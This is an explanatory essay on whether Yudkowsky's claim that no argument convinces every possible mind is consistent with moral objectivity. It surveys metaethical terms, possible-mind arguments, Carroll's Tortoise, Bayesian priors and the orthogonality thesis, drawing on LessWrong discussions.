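# "No universally compelling arguments" and the claim that morality is objective: whether the two fit together, and what to call a view that holds both

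## Two claims that seemed to contradict each other

Metaethics is the study of what people mean when they call an act right or wrong, and what, if anything, makes such a statement true. In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published a long series of blog essays on the subject. Two of his claims have puzzled readers ever since. He held that no argument, however good, could convince every possible mind. He also held that some things really are right and others really are wrong, and he denied being a relativist. Many readers thought these claims contradicted each other. They also disagreed about how to classify his view, and some called him a relativist, some a subjectivist and some a realist.

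### The essays of 2008

The essays came out on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of it. Yudkowsky's *Metaethics Sequence* lists thirty-eight of them in order and gives 20 June to 22 August 2008 as the main period. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Heading Toward Morality*, a notice for people rereading the essays, he said in the opening essay that he had been leading up to the subject of morality for several months.

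The claim about arguments came six days later, in the second essay on the list. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*, dates it to 26 June and passes on a summary of the reasoning, which is that minds are physical processes, so in theory one could specify a mind that draws any conclusion from any argument. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". Whether an argument persuades depends on how the mind considering it works. A universally compelling argument would have to convince every mind exposed to it, however that mind worked, and Yudkowsky thought that no argument could.

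Yudkowsky pressed the point largely because of AI. He wanted to know how to build what he called a Friendly AI, roughly a powerful system with goals that are good for people, and he kept meeting the hope that any sufficiently advanced mind must discover the true morality by itself, which would make most of that work unnecessary. Some who hold this hope believe they already have the principle that no such mind could refuse. His example was the novelist John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of a science-fiction trilogy to a morality that must persuade any AI. Others admit that they don't know the answer and trust an AI, once free of its makers' flaws, to arrive at virtues they could never have taught it. Yudkowsky thought this motive more decent, and said he had shared it in 1996, but he still thought the hope mistaken. If persuasion depends on how a mind works, somebody has to build the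 mind so that moral arguments persuade it.

One of the first commenters, who professed to be a moral realist at heart, was unconvinced. The commenter wrote that an AI with enough knowledge of what humans think about right and wrong might work out which views are correct, and that tight human constraints could spoil the result. Yudkowsky asked in reply what code would run while the AI made that judgment, and where the code would have come from.

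Yudkowsky also wrote, more broadly, that whatever people mean by validity, justification or even objectivity, they cannot rest it on an argument that would win over all physically possible minds. Taken literally, this removes one foundation that people have wanted for objectivity, and Yudkowsky could still look for another. But it is easy to read as an attack on objectivity itself.

In early July, Yudkowsky published two dialogues. According to LessWrong's page of summaries, one discusses the idea that morality is a subset of our desires, and the other the idea that it is an absolute external truth. He gave his own account of the word "right" at the end of the month. On 14 August, seven weeks after the claim about arguments, he denied being a relativist in an essay titled "The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?". The essay compares humans with the Pebblesorters, an imagined species that cares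 only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are in fact prime numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that humans are better than the Pebblesorters, and that he was neither joking nor giving "good" a private meaning. He concluded, "I really don't consider myself a moral relativist—not even in the slightest!" Some early commenters called the position relativism anyway.

### Why a reader feels a clash

Five years later the matter was still open, and ChrisHallquist (2013) asked other LessWrong readers the question in his title, *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* More than two hundred comments followed. The one with the most votes, by a user named Ishaan, starts with the puzzle that Yudkowsky claims both that "morality isn't arbitrary and we can make definitive statements about it" and that there are no universally compelling arguments.

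As stated, the two claims are formally consistent, but they seem to clash because most people add two assumptions without noticing. The first is that if murder is wrong as a matter of fact, a careful enough thinker should be able to discover this, as with other facts. The second is that the reasons that convince one careful thinker should convince any other. So when Yudkowsky says that some mind could hear the whole case against murder and stay unmoved, he seems to imply that the wrongness of murder is not a fact but a preference that some minds have and others lack.

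Yudkowsky anticipated this reaction. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* begins with people who cannot bear the thought of a disagreement that no argument could end. He thought they assumed that if nothing could persuade certain people that the sky is blue, then its colour is only a matter of personal opinion. The example has nothing to do with morality, and he meant his claim about arguments to cover every subject.

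One claim in Yudkowsky's August essay seems to contradict his June claim that no argument could convince every mind. In August he wrote that he would expect any logically omniscient reasoner, meaning a mind that sees everything that follows from what it knows, to agree that human morality is not arbitrary. The two claims are compatible if logically omniscient reasoners are a narrower group than all possible minds, or if a mind can agree that human morality is not arbitrary without adopting it. A hasty reader will miss both possibilities and conclude that Yudkowsky changed his mind.

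Showing that Yudkowsky's claims are consistent is not enough to vindicate him, because one also has to ask whether the morality they describe deserves the word "objective". Rob Bensinger, replying to Ishaan in ChrisHallquist's discussion, observed that both claims hold equally well for ice cream. Bensinger prefers vanilla to chocolate. The preference has definite physical causes, he cannot will himself out of it, and anyone can make true statements about it, yet no argument would make every possible mind like vanilla. Bensinger raised the comparison because he saw no puzzle in holding both claims. But hardly anyone would say on these grounds that vanilla is objectively the better flavour, and people who call slavery wrong usually think they are making a different kind of claim.

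### What the labels mean

The participants did not share a vocabulary for asking this question, although the terms they used all have technical uses. In that one discussion, Ishaan grouped Yudkowsky with the moral realists, the user buybuydandavis could not tell whether Yudkowsky was a subjectivist or a universalist, and the user TheAncientGeek objected that a subjectivist can also call morality non-arbitrary.

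Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences state things that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses as examples the claims that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise and that Nyx is a black cat. A cognitivist thinks both claims report something that the facts may or may not bear out. Non-cognitivists deny this about moral claims. The encyclopedia's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes them as holding that moral statements have, roughly, no truth conditions, and that people who utter them are typically expressing something other than a belief. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" does no more than say "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone.

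An error theorist agrees with the cognitivist that moral sentences are meant to state facts, but thinks that none of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this view to atheism. An atheist grants that "God loves you" is an attempt to state a fact, but thinks the attempt fails because God does not exist. Similarly, the error theorist thinks that someone who says "Stealing is wrong" ascribes a property to stealing, but that nothing has that property.

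Moral realism has a loose and a strict definition, and much of the disagreement over Yudkowsky depends on which one a person means. On the loose definition, a realist believes only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Anyone who thinks it is true that slavery is wrong, and means "true" in the ordinary way, qualifies. The strict definition adds that the true claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon and would still be if everybody believed otherwise. It is also a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, but that would change if everybody came to think it was worth less. Moral facts could depend on what people think, as the price does, and still satisfy the loose definition, but not the strict one.

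Strict realists accept that whether an act is wrong often depends on what went on in somebody's mind, such as the intention behind it or the pain it caused, but they deny that people's opinion of cruelty is what makes it wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the addition belongs in the definition. Some hold that letting moral facts depend on us in any fundamental way changes the subject. Others, who also call themselves realists, think that some dependence on human nature may be acceptable.

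According to moral subjectivism, the attitudes of some person or group make moral claims true. In its simplest form, "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", so it is true whenever the speaker disapproves of stealing. Subjectivism is a cognitivist view and allows that many moral claims are true, so a subjectivist can be a realist by the loose definition, though not by the strict one.

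Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or group, none of which is privileged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example "Polygamy is morally wrong", which on this view may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. If nobody specifies a society, the claim is neither true nor false. Most relativists think the standards that count are those of the person making the judgment, though some think they are those of the person whose conduct is in question.

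People often confuse relativism with subjectivism. The two overlap, but they answer different questions. Someone who believes that different duties bind different castes, and that this is true regardless of anyone's attitudes, is a relativist but also, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, an objectivist. Someone who believes that attitudes make moral claims true, but that a single set of attitudes settles the matter for everyone, is a subjectivist but not a relativist. So when Yudkowsky firmly denied being a relativist, he had not yet said whether he was a subjectivist.

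The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism contrasts it with moral objectivism, which it describes as a combination of three claims: moral judgments are ordinarily true or false universally, some are true, and people can sometimes be justified in accepting the true ones, on evidence available to any reasonable and well-informed person. These claims don't imply that the evidence would persuade an unreasonable person, or a mind with nothing human about it. How much depends on the word "reasonable" is a separate question.

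### The questions a judge has to answer

Deciding whether the two claims fit together requires answering several questions in order, because each answer changes what the next question means.

1. Which minds does the claim about arguments cover? "Every mind" might take in any physical system that someone could build and call a mind. It might mean every competent reasoner, that is, every mind that draws valid inferences and learns from evidence, whatever its goals. Or it might mean every healthy human being, and here Yudkowsky himself allowed that some arguments could succeed with all of them.
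2. Does a claim need the agreement of all those minds in order to be true? The chain of thought behind the clash assumes that it does, or at least that permanent disagreement is a bad sign.
3. If a mind knows what is right, must that knowledge move it? Motivational internalists hold that whoever judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists deny this. The answer affects what it means to say that a moral argument failed to convince a mind, which could have rejected the conclusion or could have accepted it and not cared.
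4. What does the word "right" refer to? If humans and Pebblesorters each have a word that guides what they do, they may be disagreeing about one thing or talking about two.
5. Which label fits a person who gives Yudkowsky's answers? This depends on the answers, and also on whether one asks for realism in the loose or the strict sense.
6. How much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his readers survives once everybody uses the words in the same way? Some of his critics may have misread him, and others may have understood him perfectly well and thought him wrong.

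## Decide which minds the argument is supposed to convince

Yudkowsky argues in two ways that no argument could convince every mind. One relies on the number of possible minds, and the other on the fact that minds are physical. The second is much stronger, but neither is worth much until we know which minds "every mind" includes.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky had described the range of possible minds a day earlier, on 25 June 2008, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. People kept asking him what artificial intelligences would be like, and he thought it a trick question. Humans all share one brain architecture, whereas "AI" covers nearly every other possible mind, so two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He drew a map of possible minds on which the whole human species is a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of smarter minds that we would still recognise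 as people, then a region of whatever those people might grow into, and beyond that are far stranger minds.

A bit is a choice between 0 and 1, so a description n bits long can come out in 2ⁿ different ways. Yudkowsky considered only minds that can be described in a trillion bits or less, which allows for about two to the trillionth power of them, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. A claim about all these minds, such as "this argument convinces every mind," is false if even one is an exception, so it has that many chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind of some kind exists, such as "some mind rejects this argument," has just as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky wrote that this "would seem to argue" that for every argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind doesn't accept it.

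In May 2013 a LessWrong reader asked for help with this reasoning, which they thought was faulty. They first objected that "sweeping claims about all minds are almost always false" sounded like a sweeping claim about all minds, but they accepted the reply that it is a claim about claims. Their next objection was better. Almost all prime numbers are odd, and 2 is prime, but it doesn't follow that 2 is odd. Someone who knows that 2 is even has no reason to doubt it on hearing that a prime picked at random would almost certainly be odd. Likewise, someone who believes that a particular argument would convince every mind didn't pick that argument at random. They have reasons for their belief, good or bad, that the count doesn't address.

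A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made the same point with the numbers from one to a trillion. The claim that they are all positive has a trillion chances to be false, but it is true. There are such claims about minds too. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop or run forever. If we treat each of Yudkowsky's trillion-bit descriptions as a computer program, then none of the two to the trillionth power minds in his set can do this. We can know this without inspecting them one at a time, because the proof relies on something they all have in common.

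One defender of the count replied to the 2013 reader with an argument from probability. If any given mind has an even chance of accepting some argument, the chance that two minds both accept it is a quarter, the chance that three do is an eighth, and so on. If each mind's chance is 99.9 per cent instead, the combined chance still falls toward zero, but more slowly. But multiplying the chances assumes that the minds' verdicts are independent. Anyone who thinks that every mind must accept an argument presumably thinks that some feature common to all minds makes them accept it, and in that case the verdicts are not independent. The defender saw this and answered that believers in such a feature have to show that it exists.

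The count seems to me to support no more than that. Others in the discussion said much the same, that nobody should believe they have a universally compelling argument without a good reason.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI, is suitably cautious. It considers a billion yes-or-no design choices and concludes only that a claim about every possible AI is "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one.

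Yudkowsky wrote that somewhere among all the possible minds is one with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". This excludes contradictions, such as a program that solves Turing's problem, which we won't find however many programs we search. So before using the count against a persuasive argument, we need to know that a mind could hear the argument and reject it without contradiction.

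### Building a mind that refuses

For any argument that one mind accepts, there could be another mind that hears it and doesn't accept it. The physical argument for this starts from the fact that every thought, conclusion and decision takes place in a physical system. Suppose a mind hears a persuasive argument, and one of its transistors then outputs +3 volts, which registers assent. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky imagines a near copy of this mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which registers dissent. This breaks no law of nature, because the builder put the man there, and any mechanism with the same effect would work as well.

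A claim about all minds fails if there is one exception, however improbable, and Yudkowsky's method produces an exception for any argument. Readers in 2013 suggested simpler exceptions, such as a mind that simulates another mind and reverses its verdicts, or a program that prints the number 3 whatever anyone tells it.

Yudkowsky wrote that rescuing the universal argument would take a little blue woman who climbs out of nowhere and strangles the grey man, because with such a good argument the output simply has to be +3 volts. A commenter asked how the two figures differed, and whether something might cause the blue woman to appear every time. An engineer could build a particular mind so that she does, but could also build one without her. For an argument to be universally compelling, she would have to appear in every mind, including those built without her.

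Yudkowsky thought that people believe in the blue woman without noticing it, because they picture a ghost in the machine. In an earlier essay, *Ghosts in the Machine*, he says people imagine that a programmer gives instructions to somebody inside the computer, who looks them over and decides whether to follow them. In stories he quotes from programming tutors, some students filled their programs with comments explaining what they needed the computer to do, although computers skip comments. Another student's program always printed zero because it printed a total before calculating it. The student felt that the right solution was logical and that the computer should reorder the steps. But there is nobody inside the computer to notice the logic. An AI consists entirely of its program, so the program cannot also be advice that the AI considers.

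A program can still do things its makers could not have done themselves. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. But however obviously good a move was, Deep Blue played it only if the code they wrote selected it. An AI could even review its own code and ask for changes, but somebody would have had to build the part that does the reviewing.

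If every mind contained a ghost with a core of good sense that no programming could alter, a sound argument might reach that core in any mind. Yudkowsky thought philosophers made a similar mistake when they imagined that removing all of a thinker's assumptions would leave a perfectly impartial judge, because he thought it would leave a rock. *Created Already In Motion*, published on 1 July, explains why nobody can argue with a rock. Even if you give it premises and rules for drawing conclusions from them, it will never draw a conclusion, because that is something a system does, and adding another sentence won't make the rock do it. A mind needs a working way of getting from premises to conclusions before an argument can affect it.

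One commenter on the June essay doubted that the grey man was part of the mind. The commenter imagined a computer copy of their own mind, connected to a device that detects the question "is the sky blue" and resets the copy to the state it was in after someone asked whether the sky was green. They would call the copy a mind and consider the device external to it. By that standard, the grey man has only tampered with the output of a mind that agrees, so he hasn't produced one that disagrees.

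This is a good objection to the illustration, but it doesn't show that any argument is universally compelling, because the refusal doesn't have to be in a separate part of the mind. A builder could spread it through the whole system, for instance by giving the mind starting assumptions under which the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion. One might then doubt whether the system reasons well or should be called a mind, and physics alone can't settle those questions.

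### Three readings of "every mind"

If "every mind" means every physical system that someone might call a mind, it is almost trivial that no argument convinces them all, since no argument convinces the program that prints 3. A commenter on the 2008 essay was puzzled that Yudkowsky had bothered to make the point. The commenter doubted that anyone "not made of straw" had ever denied that irrational minds were possible, since we meet them every day, and thought the related position worth taking seriously was that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. Somebody else replied that few people would say their arguments should convince absolutely anyone, but that most people argue as though they should.

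The complaint is largely right about the people Yudkowsky was criticising. They hoped to persuade any sufficiently advanced AI, and a program that prints 3 is not an advanced AI. One of them, James Andrix, wrote in the comments that any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI with no other goals would adopt a particular moral principle. Very roughly, the principle was to increase your ability to think about morality, because this ability would help with almost any goal the AI might later choose. Andrix did not think the principle would make an AI safe, because the AI might decide to turn people into efficient brains.

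The attack on the ghost is a better reply to Andrix than pointing to rocks and simple programs, which does nothing to refute him. An AI with no goals has no reason to improve its thinking, and another commenter pictured one that did nothing. Such an AI would look for a goal only if somebody had built it to. Andrix more or less granted this when he wrote that an AI whose decision-making produced no goals should be designed to think harder.

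If "every mind" means every normal human being, the claim is empirical. Yudkowsky's example of an argument that might compel "any neurologically intact human" was the one he used to make people let an AI out of its box. He was alluding to role-playing games in which he played a captive AI and tried to talk his way out, and according to a footnote he was joking. He also remarked that convincing all humans is hardly the same, philosophically, as convincing all minds. One commenter asked what the difference was. Human brains are all built to much the same plan, so an argument might convince everybody because it was sound, or because it exploited a weakness that everybody has.

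To find out whether such an argument exists, one would have to try it on people. One neurologically intact person who understood it and remained unconvinced would refute the claim. The tester would need to decide beforehand who counts as neurologically intact. Otherwise they could diagnose each person who remained unconvinced as damaged, and the argument would never fail.

The contested reading takes "every mind" to mean every competent reasoner. Phil Goetz, another commenter in 2008, complained that Yudkowsky used "mind" to mean something like any computable function, when it ought to mean a program that controls an agent with goals in the real world. The real world restricts what such a program can be like, and the restrictions multiply if it also has to look after itself and compete with others of its kind for resources. Goetz thought that sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than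 human minds do. If so, the two to the trillionth power descriptions are a poor guide to the variety of competent reasoners, since most of them may not describe anything that could cope with the world.

A much later commenter, with recent machine learning in mind, applied this thought to factual beliefs. An AI that can handle general tasks needs an accurate model of the world, so if it sees plenty of evidence that the sky is blue, it will tend to believe that. The commenter expected such AIs to know what humans value as well, but didn't think knowing those values would make the AIs share them.

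The usual objection to the competent-reasoner reading is that it is circular. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* already mocks people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is "by definition" not a mind. In the 2013 discussions, one participant observed that we have to draw the line between minds and non-minds somewhere between a tape recorder that shouts "2 + 2 = 5" forever and our own brain, and that where we draw it determines which arguments are universal. Another showed that the same trick would make ice cream universally delicious, because we could say that anything that doesn't like it lacks some property required to be a mind.

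The reply is decisive against anyone who makes agreement with an argument part of the definition of competence and then finds it remarkable that all competent reasoners agree with it. But competence can be defined in other ways. One participant suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind is one that tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. Another proposed, less seriously, that it is anything effective enough in the real world to threaten one's values. A paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is highly competent and wants only to make paperclips, meets the second definition. So does the flu virus, and someone objected that it can't be taught mathematics.

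A third suggestion was to count only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. A mind that doesn't want to die and knows that a drink would kill it, but concludes that it should have the drink, would soon die. We can exclude such a mind without considering whether the argument in dispute would convince it.

A definition like this leaves open whether all competent reasoners would accept a given argument, and the answer could depend on the subject. A mind that is wrong about what is poisonous will soon come to harm, but it is much less clear that a mind indifferent to cruelty will. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

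### Persuading a mind and binding it

The reader who criticised the count in May 2013 also objected that Yudkowsky used "compelling" to mean persuasive. The reader thought that no important philosopher had believed in arguments that persuade everybody, and offered Immanuel Kant as an example of what philosophers do believe. Kant's categorical imperative is the rule that we should act only on principles that we could will to be laws for everyone. On the reader's account, Kant thought that everyone was rationally committed to this rule, though he did not expect everyone who heard it to agree. Similarly, a person who accepts the premises of a valid proof is committed to its conclusion even if they never work it out. Kant applied the rule only to minds that are capable of action, since morality does not apply to the rest.

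Others asked the reader to explain "committed" without using that word or "rational". The reader proposed that an argument is universally compelling if no mind with coherent beliefs could have reasons to reject it. On this definition, the grey man doesn't refute Kant, because a Kantian can reply that the mind with the trapdoor, which rejects the argument, has contradicted itself. The number of possible minds doesn't refute Kant either, because it doesn't matter how many of them are incoherent.

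One critic answered that a mind could start out firmly convinced that the argument was wrong and then give up every belief that conflicted with this, including the laws of logic if necessary. Its remaining beliefs would be coherent. The reader had to reply that some beliefs come with being a mind, such as the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Even if that is right about logic, it would take a separate argument to show that a moral principle also comes with being a mind.

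The same critic tried a counterexample to Kant. Someone could coherently want to maximize paperclips and want everyone else to maximize magnets, even though this means wanting others to follow a different rule from their own. The reader agreed that preferences can work like that, but said the categorical imperative concerns reasons that don't depend on preferences. If two people have the same evidence for a claim, neither can coherently think that it gives only one of them a reason to believe it. Reasons for action that don't depend on preferences would apply to everyone in the same way.

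This makes the Kantian position clearer, but a paperclip maximizer could agree that such reasons would apply to everyone if they existed, and deny that they do. The Kantian still has to show that this denial is incoherent, and nobody in the discussion did. The reader, who was not a Kantian on this point, conceded that the burden of proof might lie with the Kantians.

The difference between persuading and binding matters little in practice to someone designing an AI. A machine that ignores a moral principle it is rationally committed to behaves just like one that was never committed to it. The difference matters more to whether morality is objective. A Kantian can agree with Yudkowsky that objectivity can't depend on persuading every possible mind, because the Kantian tries to base it on an argument that binds every mind capable of action, including those it fails to persuade.

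## Ask whether a claim needs universal agreement to be true

Some people have used Yudkowsky's claim about arguments to attack moral realism. In 2013 a LessWrong reader reported that somebody had cited "no universally compelling arguments" to them as a decisive refutation of it, apparently thinking that this was the accepted view on the site. Written out, the refutation goes like this:

1. If morality were objective, some argument would convince every mind of the moral truths.
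2. No argument convinces every mind.
3. So morality is not objective.

Yudkowsky accepts the second step and denies the conclusion, so he must reject the first. Chris Hallquist had asked LessWrong readers why people misunderstood the essays, and he defended Yudkowsky on this point in a follow-up post on 5 November 2013. Hallquist argued that mathematics and science have no universally compelling arguments either. If objectivity required them, there would be no objective fact about how old the Earth is, and few critics of moral realism want to say that.

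Hallquist wrote the post because of an exchange with a reader who mostly agreed that there were no universally compelling arguments but still wished there were. Hallquist asked why this should threaten the objectivity of morality but not that of mathematics or science. The reader was baffled, and replied that of course those subjects had such arguments. Hallquist had thought it obvious that Yudkowsky meant his claim to cover every subject, but when he reread the June essay he found that it had few concrete examples, so he collected some from Yudkowsky's other essays.

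### A tortoise who won't draw the conclusion

Hallquist's first example is a mind that doesn't follow modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer B from "A" and "if A, then B". He took it from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll, a mathematician as well as the creator of Alice, published in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise present Achilles with a small piece of Euclid's geometry:

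- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) In a certain triangle, two of the sides are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another premise, so Achilles writes it down as D, and then needs E. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him that there are several million more to come.

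Achilles can't win this way, because the Tortoise already agrees with everything in the notebook. Like the rock that nobody can argue with, the Tortoise never moves from premises to a conclusion. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that it drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published the year before drew them at once. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic.

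In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky says the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to a mind's beliefs whenever they include X and "if X, then Y". A commenter thought this only restarted the regress, because the Tortoise could ask for a second dynamic that tells him to run the first, then a third that tells him to run the second. Yudkowsky added a note explaining that a dynamic is something that happens in a physical system, not information the system stores. A mind in which the process is already happening doesn't need an instruction to start it.

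Much later, another commenter objected that having to start somewhere doesn't mean we're starting in the right place. That is correct, and it matters to anyone who wants a proof that our logic is reliable, but Hallquist didn't need such a proof. The two sides of the triangle are equal whether or not the Tortoise ever admits it, so his refusal doesn't make their equality a matter of opinion.

### Three minds and a barrel

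A mind can follow the rules of logic perfectly and still learn the wrong thing from experience. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (July 2008), Yudkowsky describes possible minds that reverse induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. They believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep reasoning in a way that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", which by their own rule is a reason to expect it to work next time.

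We trust induction largely because it has worked so far, which is itself an inductive reason. The strange minds distrust induction for a reason that is equally good by their own standards. We can't persuade them by pointing to their failures, because they take each failure as a sign that success is coming.

Simple arithmetic shows how far minds can diverge without breaking any rule of probability. A mind that follows Bayes's rule responds to new evidence by changing the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence. The rule does not determine the mind's starting beliefs, which are called its prior. Suppose three minds with different priors watch someone draw five balls from a barrel, four red and one white, and each then estimates the chance that the next ball will be red.

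The first mind thinks that every ball has the same fixed chance p of being red, and that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For any given p, the chance of drawing these five balls in this order is p⁴(1 − p). Bayes's rule weights each value of p by that chance, and the mind's estimate for the next ball is the weighted average of p:

∫p⁵(1 − p)dp ÷ ∫p⁴(1 − p)dp = (1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 5/7

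where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989) gives in its general form. After r red balls in m draws, the chance of red on the next draw is (r + 1)/(m + 2).

The second mind is certain that the barrel started with 6 red balls and 6 white ones, and that nobody puts a ball back. After these five draws, 2 red and 5 white remain, so it puts the probability that the next ball is red at 2/7. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives the same two figures, 5/7 and 2/7, but Yudkowsky doesn't specify what the second mind believes about the barrel.

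The third mind is certain that whoever filled the barrel chose each ball independently, with a 1/4 chance that it would be red. The colour of one ball is then no guide to the colour of another, so this mind gives red a probability of 1/4 on every draw, whatever colours came up before. Yudkowsky used a similar example elsewhere, with a monkey tossing the balls in.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's July essay gave a formula for a fourth mind that actually reasons against induction. The formula reverses Laplace's rule by adding one to the number of white balls instead of the number of red ones. After r red balls in m draws, it gives a probability of (m − r + 1)/(m + 2) that the next ball is red.

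| Mind | Before any draw | After 4 red, 1 white | After 6 red, 1 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 5/7 | 7/9 |
| Certain of 6 red and 6 white | 1/2 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Certain of independent balls, 1/4 red | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Laplace's rule reversed | 1/2 | 2/7 | 2/9 |

After five draws, the second and fourth minds give the same answer, although only the fourth is absurd. The second would be exactly right if someone had filled the barrel with six balls of each colour. Its estimate falls because it is certain of the mix, not because the balls aren't replaced. Zabell notes that the philosopher C. D. Broad repeated Laplace's analysis in 1918 for draws from a finite urn without replacement. If a mind starts by treating every possible mix of colours in such an urn as equally likely, its answer after these draws is still 5/7.

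Certainty also explains why the second and third minds can't learn what is in the barrel. A more open-minded version of the third might give its own theory a 99 per cent chance of being true and the first mind's theory 1 per cent. After 4 red balls and 1 white, Bayes's rule raises that 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. After 8 red and 2 white, it is about 70 per cent. A mind that starts by giving the first mind's theory a probability of exactly zero can never raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

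The number of balls in the barrel is still an objective fact. Somebody could tip the barrel over and count them. If the four minds each still gave a different number after that, at most one of them would be right.

### The realist's answer to the slogan

Hallquist admitted that minds like these probably wouldn't evolve anywhere, or survive for long if somebody built them. He found it easier to imagine a mind that copes well with the world but is hopeless on one question. His example was young-earth creationism, the belief that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago. It used to disturb him that some creationists might never change their minds, whatever the evidence and however long they lived. He didn't know whether any human was like that, but such a mind is clearly possible, and the thought no longer bothered him. If that possibility doesn't make us doubt that the Earth has an objective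 age, then the possibility of a mind that no moral argument can persuade shouldn't make us doubt that there are objective moral truths.

One commenter objected that the creationist is a poor example, because creationists reason normally about barbecues and music lessons, so we can accuse them of inconsistency when they abandon those standards for geology. Hallquist replied that if nothing will persuade them to give up creationism for the sake of consistency, the charge of inconsistency isn't universally compelling either. He suspected the commenter was using "compelling" to mean what ought to convince people, whereas he and Yudkowsky meant what does convince them.

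The reader who had heard the slogan used against moral realism objected, more simply, that no serious realist believes in arguments that would persuade the insane or the very unintelligent. On this reader's account, a realist only has to show that "suitably motivated and equipped people" can discover moral truths independently, as they do mathematical truths.

This answer is enough to defeat the slogan, but it depends on what "motivated" means. Learning mathematics takes motivation, since people who are bored by it won't do the work, but a learner doesn't have to want a theorem to be true. If people can discover that cruelty is wrong only if they already care about its victims, then moral discovery needs a kind of motivation that mathematical discovery doesn't. The realist then has to explain why caring helps us see a fact and doesn't just give us a preference.

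A commenter in 2008 had a better argument for the first step of the refutation. The commenter thought that a moral code, in ordinary usage, is a system of rules that compels an agent to act. If no argument compels every agent, then no code does, so whichever code compels you does so because of who you are. Hallquist's comparison doesn't rebut this, because nobody expects the age of the Earth to compel anyone to do anything. The argument assumes that moral truths in particular must motivate those who know them, which one has to examine separately.

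### Whether values are like physics

The most common complaint about Hallquist's post was that he had considered the wrong minds. One commenter conceded that nothing would convince a rock, or a mind that rejects modus ponens, but expected every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind to conclude eventually that relativity and quantum mechanics are at least roughly correct. Such a mind could still be a paperclip maximizer, and no argument would bring it to value life, beauty or justice. Hallquist came to wonder whether some people who said they were bothered by the lack of universally compelling arguments were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis.

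The refutation of realism can be revised to account for this. Its first step would then be that if morality were objective, all competent reasoners would agree about it, given enough time and evidence. This is much harder to dismiss, because competent reasoners do seem likely to agree about physics under those conditions. But the second step becomes harder to establish, because tortoises and trapdoors don't show that competent reasoners would disagree about morality. We would need some reason to think that a mind could understand the world as well as we do, or better, and never come to share our moral beliefs.

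Physics may not pass the test so easily. Another participant pointed out that a mind can have good reasons not to be persuaded. Plenty of people benefit from ignoring scientific arguments for the sake of their religion, or unpopular truths for the sake of being liked. For any supposedly irresistible argument, one could describe a situation in which a mind gets more of what it wants by resisting. Somebody asked whether a mind could safely do this with a rule as basic as modus ponens. The answer was that it might follow the rule in most situations and drop it in others, like a person so frightened of death that they must believe they are immortal to stay sane.

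So even competent reasoners may fail to agree on physics when they have an interest in disagreeing. But this doesn't help the moral realist much. Someone who rejects the science has to ignore evidence that we can identify, while it is much harder to identify what a paperclip maximizer has overlooked.

A few participants thought that competent reasoners might converge on morality. One suggested that agents will need something like morality whenever they live in a society, can cause each other pain or pleasure, and have to share limited resources. Another replied that this also requires that no agent has much more power than an ordinary citizen. Rules of fairness suit agents who have to get along because nobody is strong enough to rule the rest. A third thought that an agent far stronger than its neighbours might instead arrive at a "conqueror morality" and work out how much it could extract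 from them without exhausting them.

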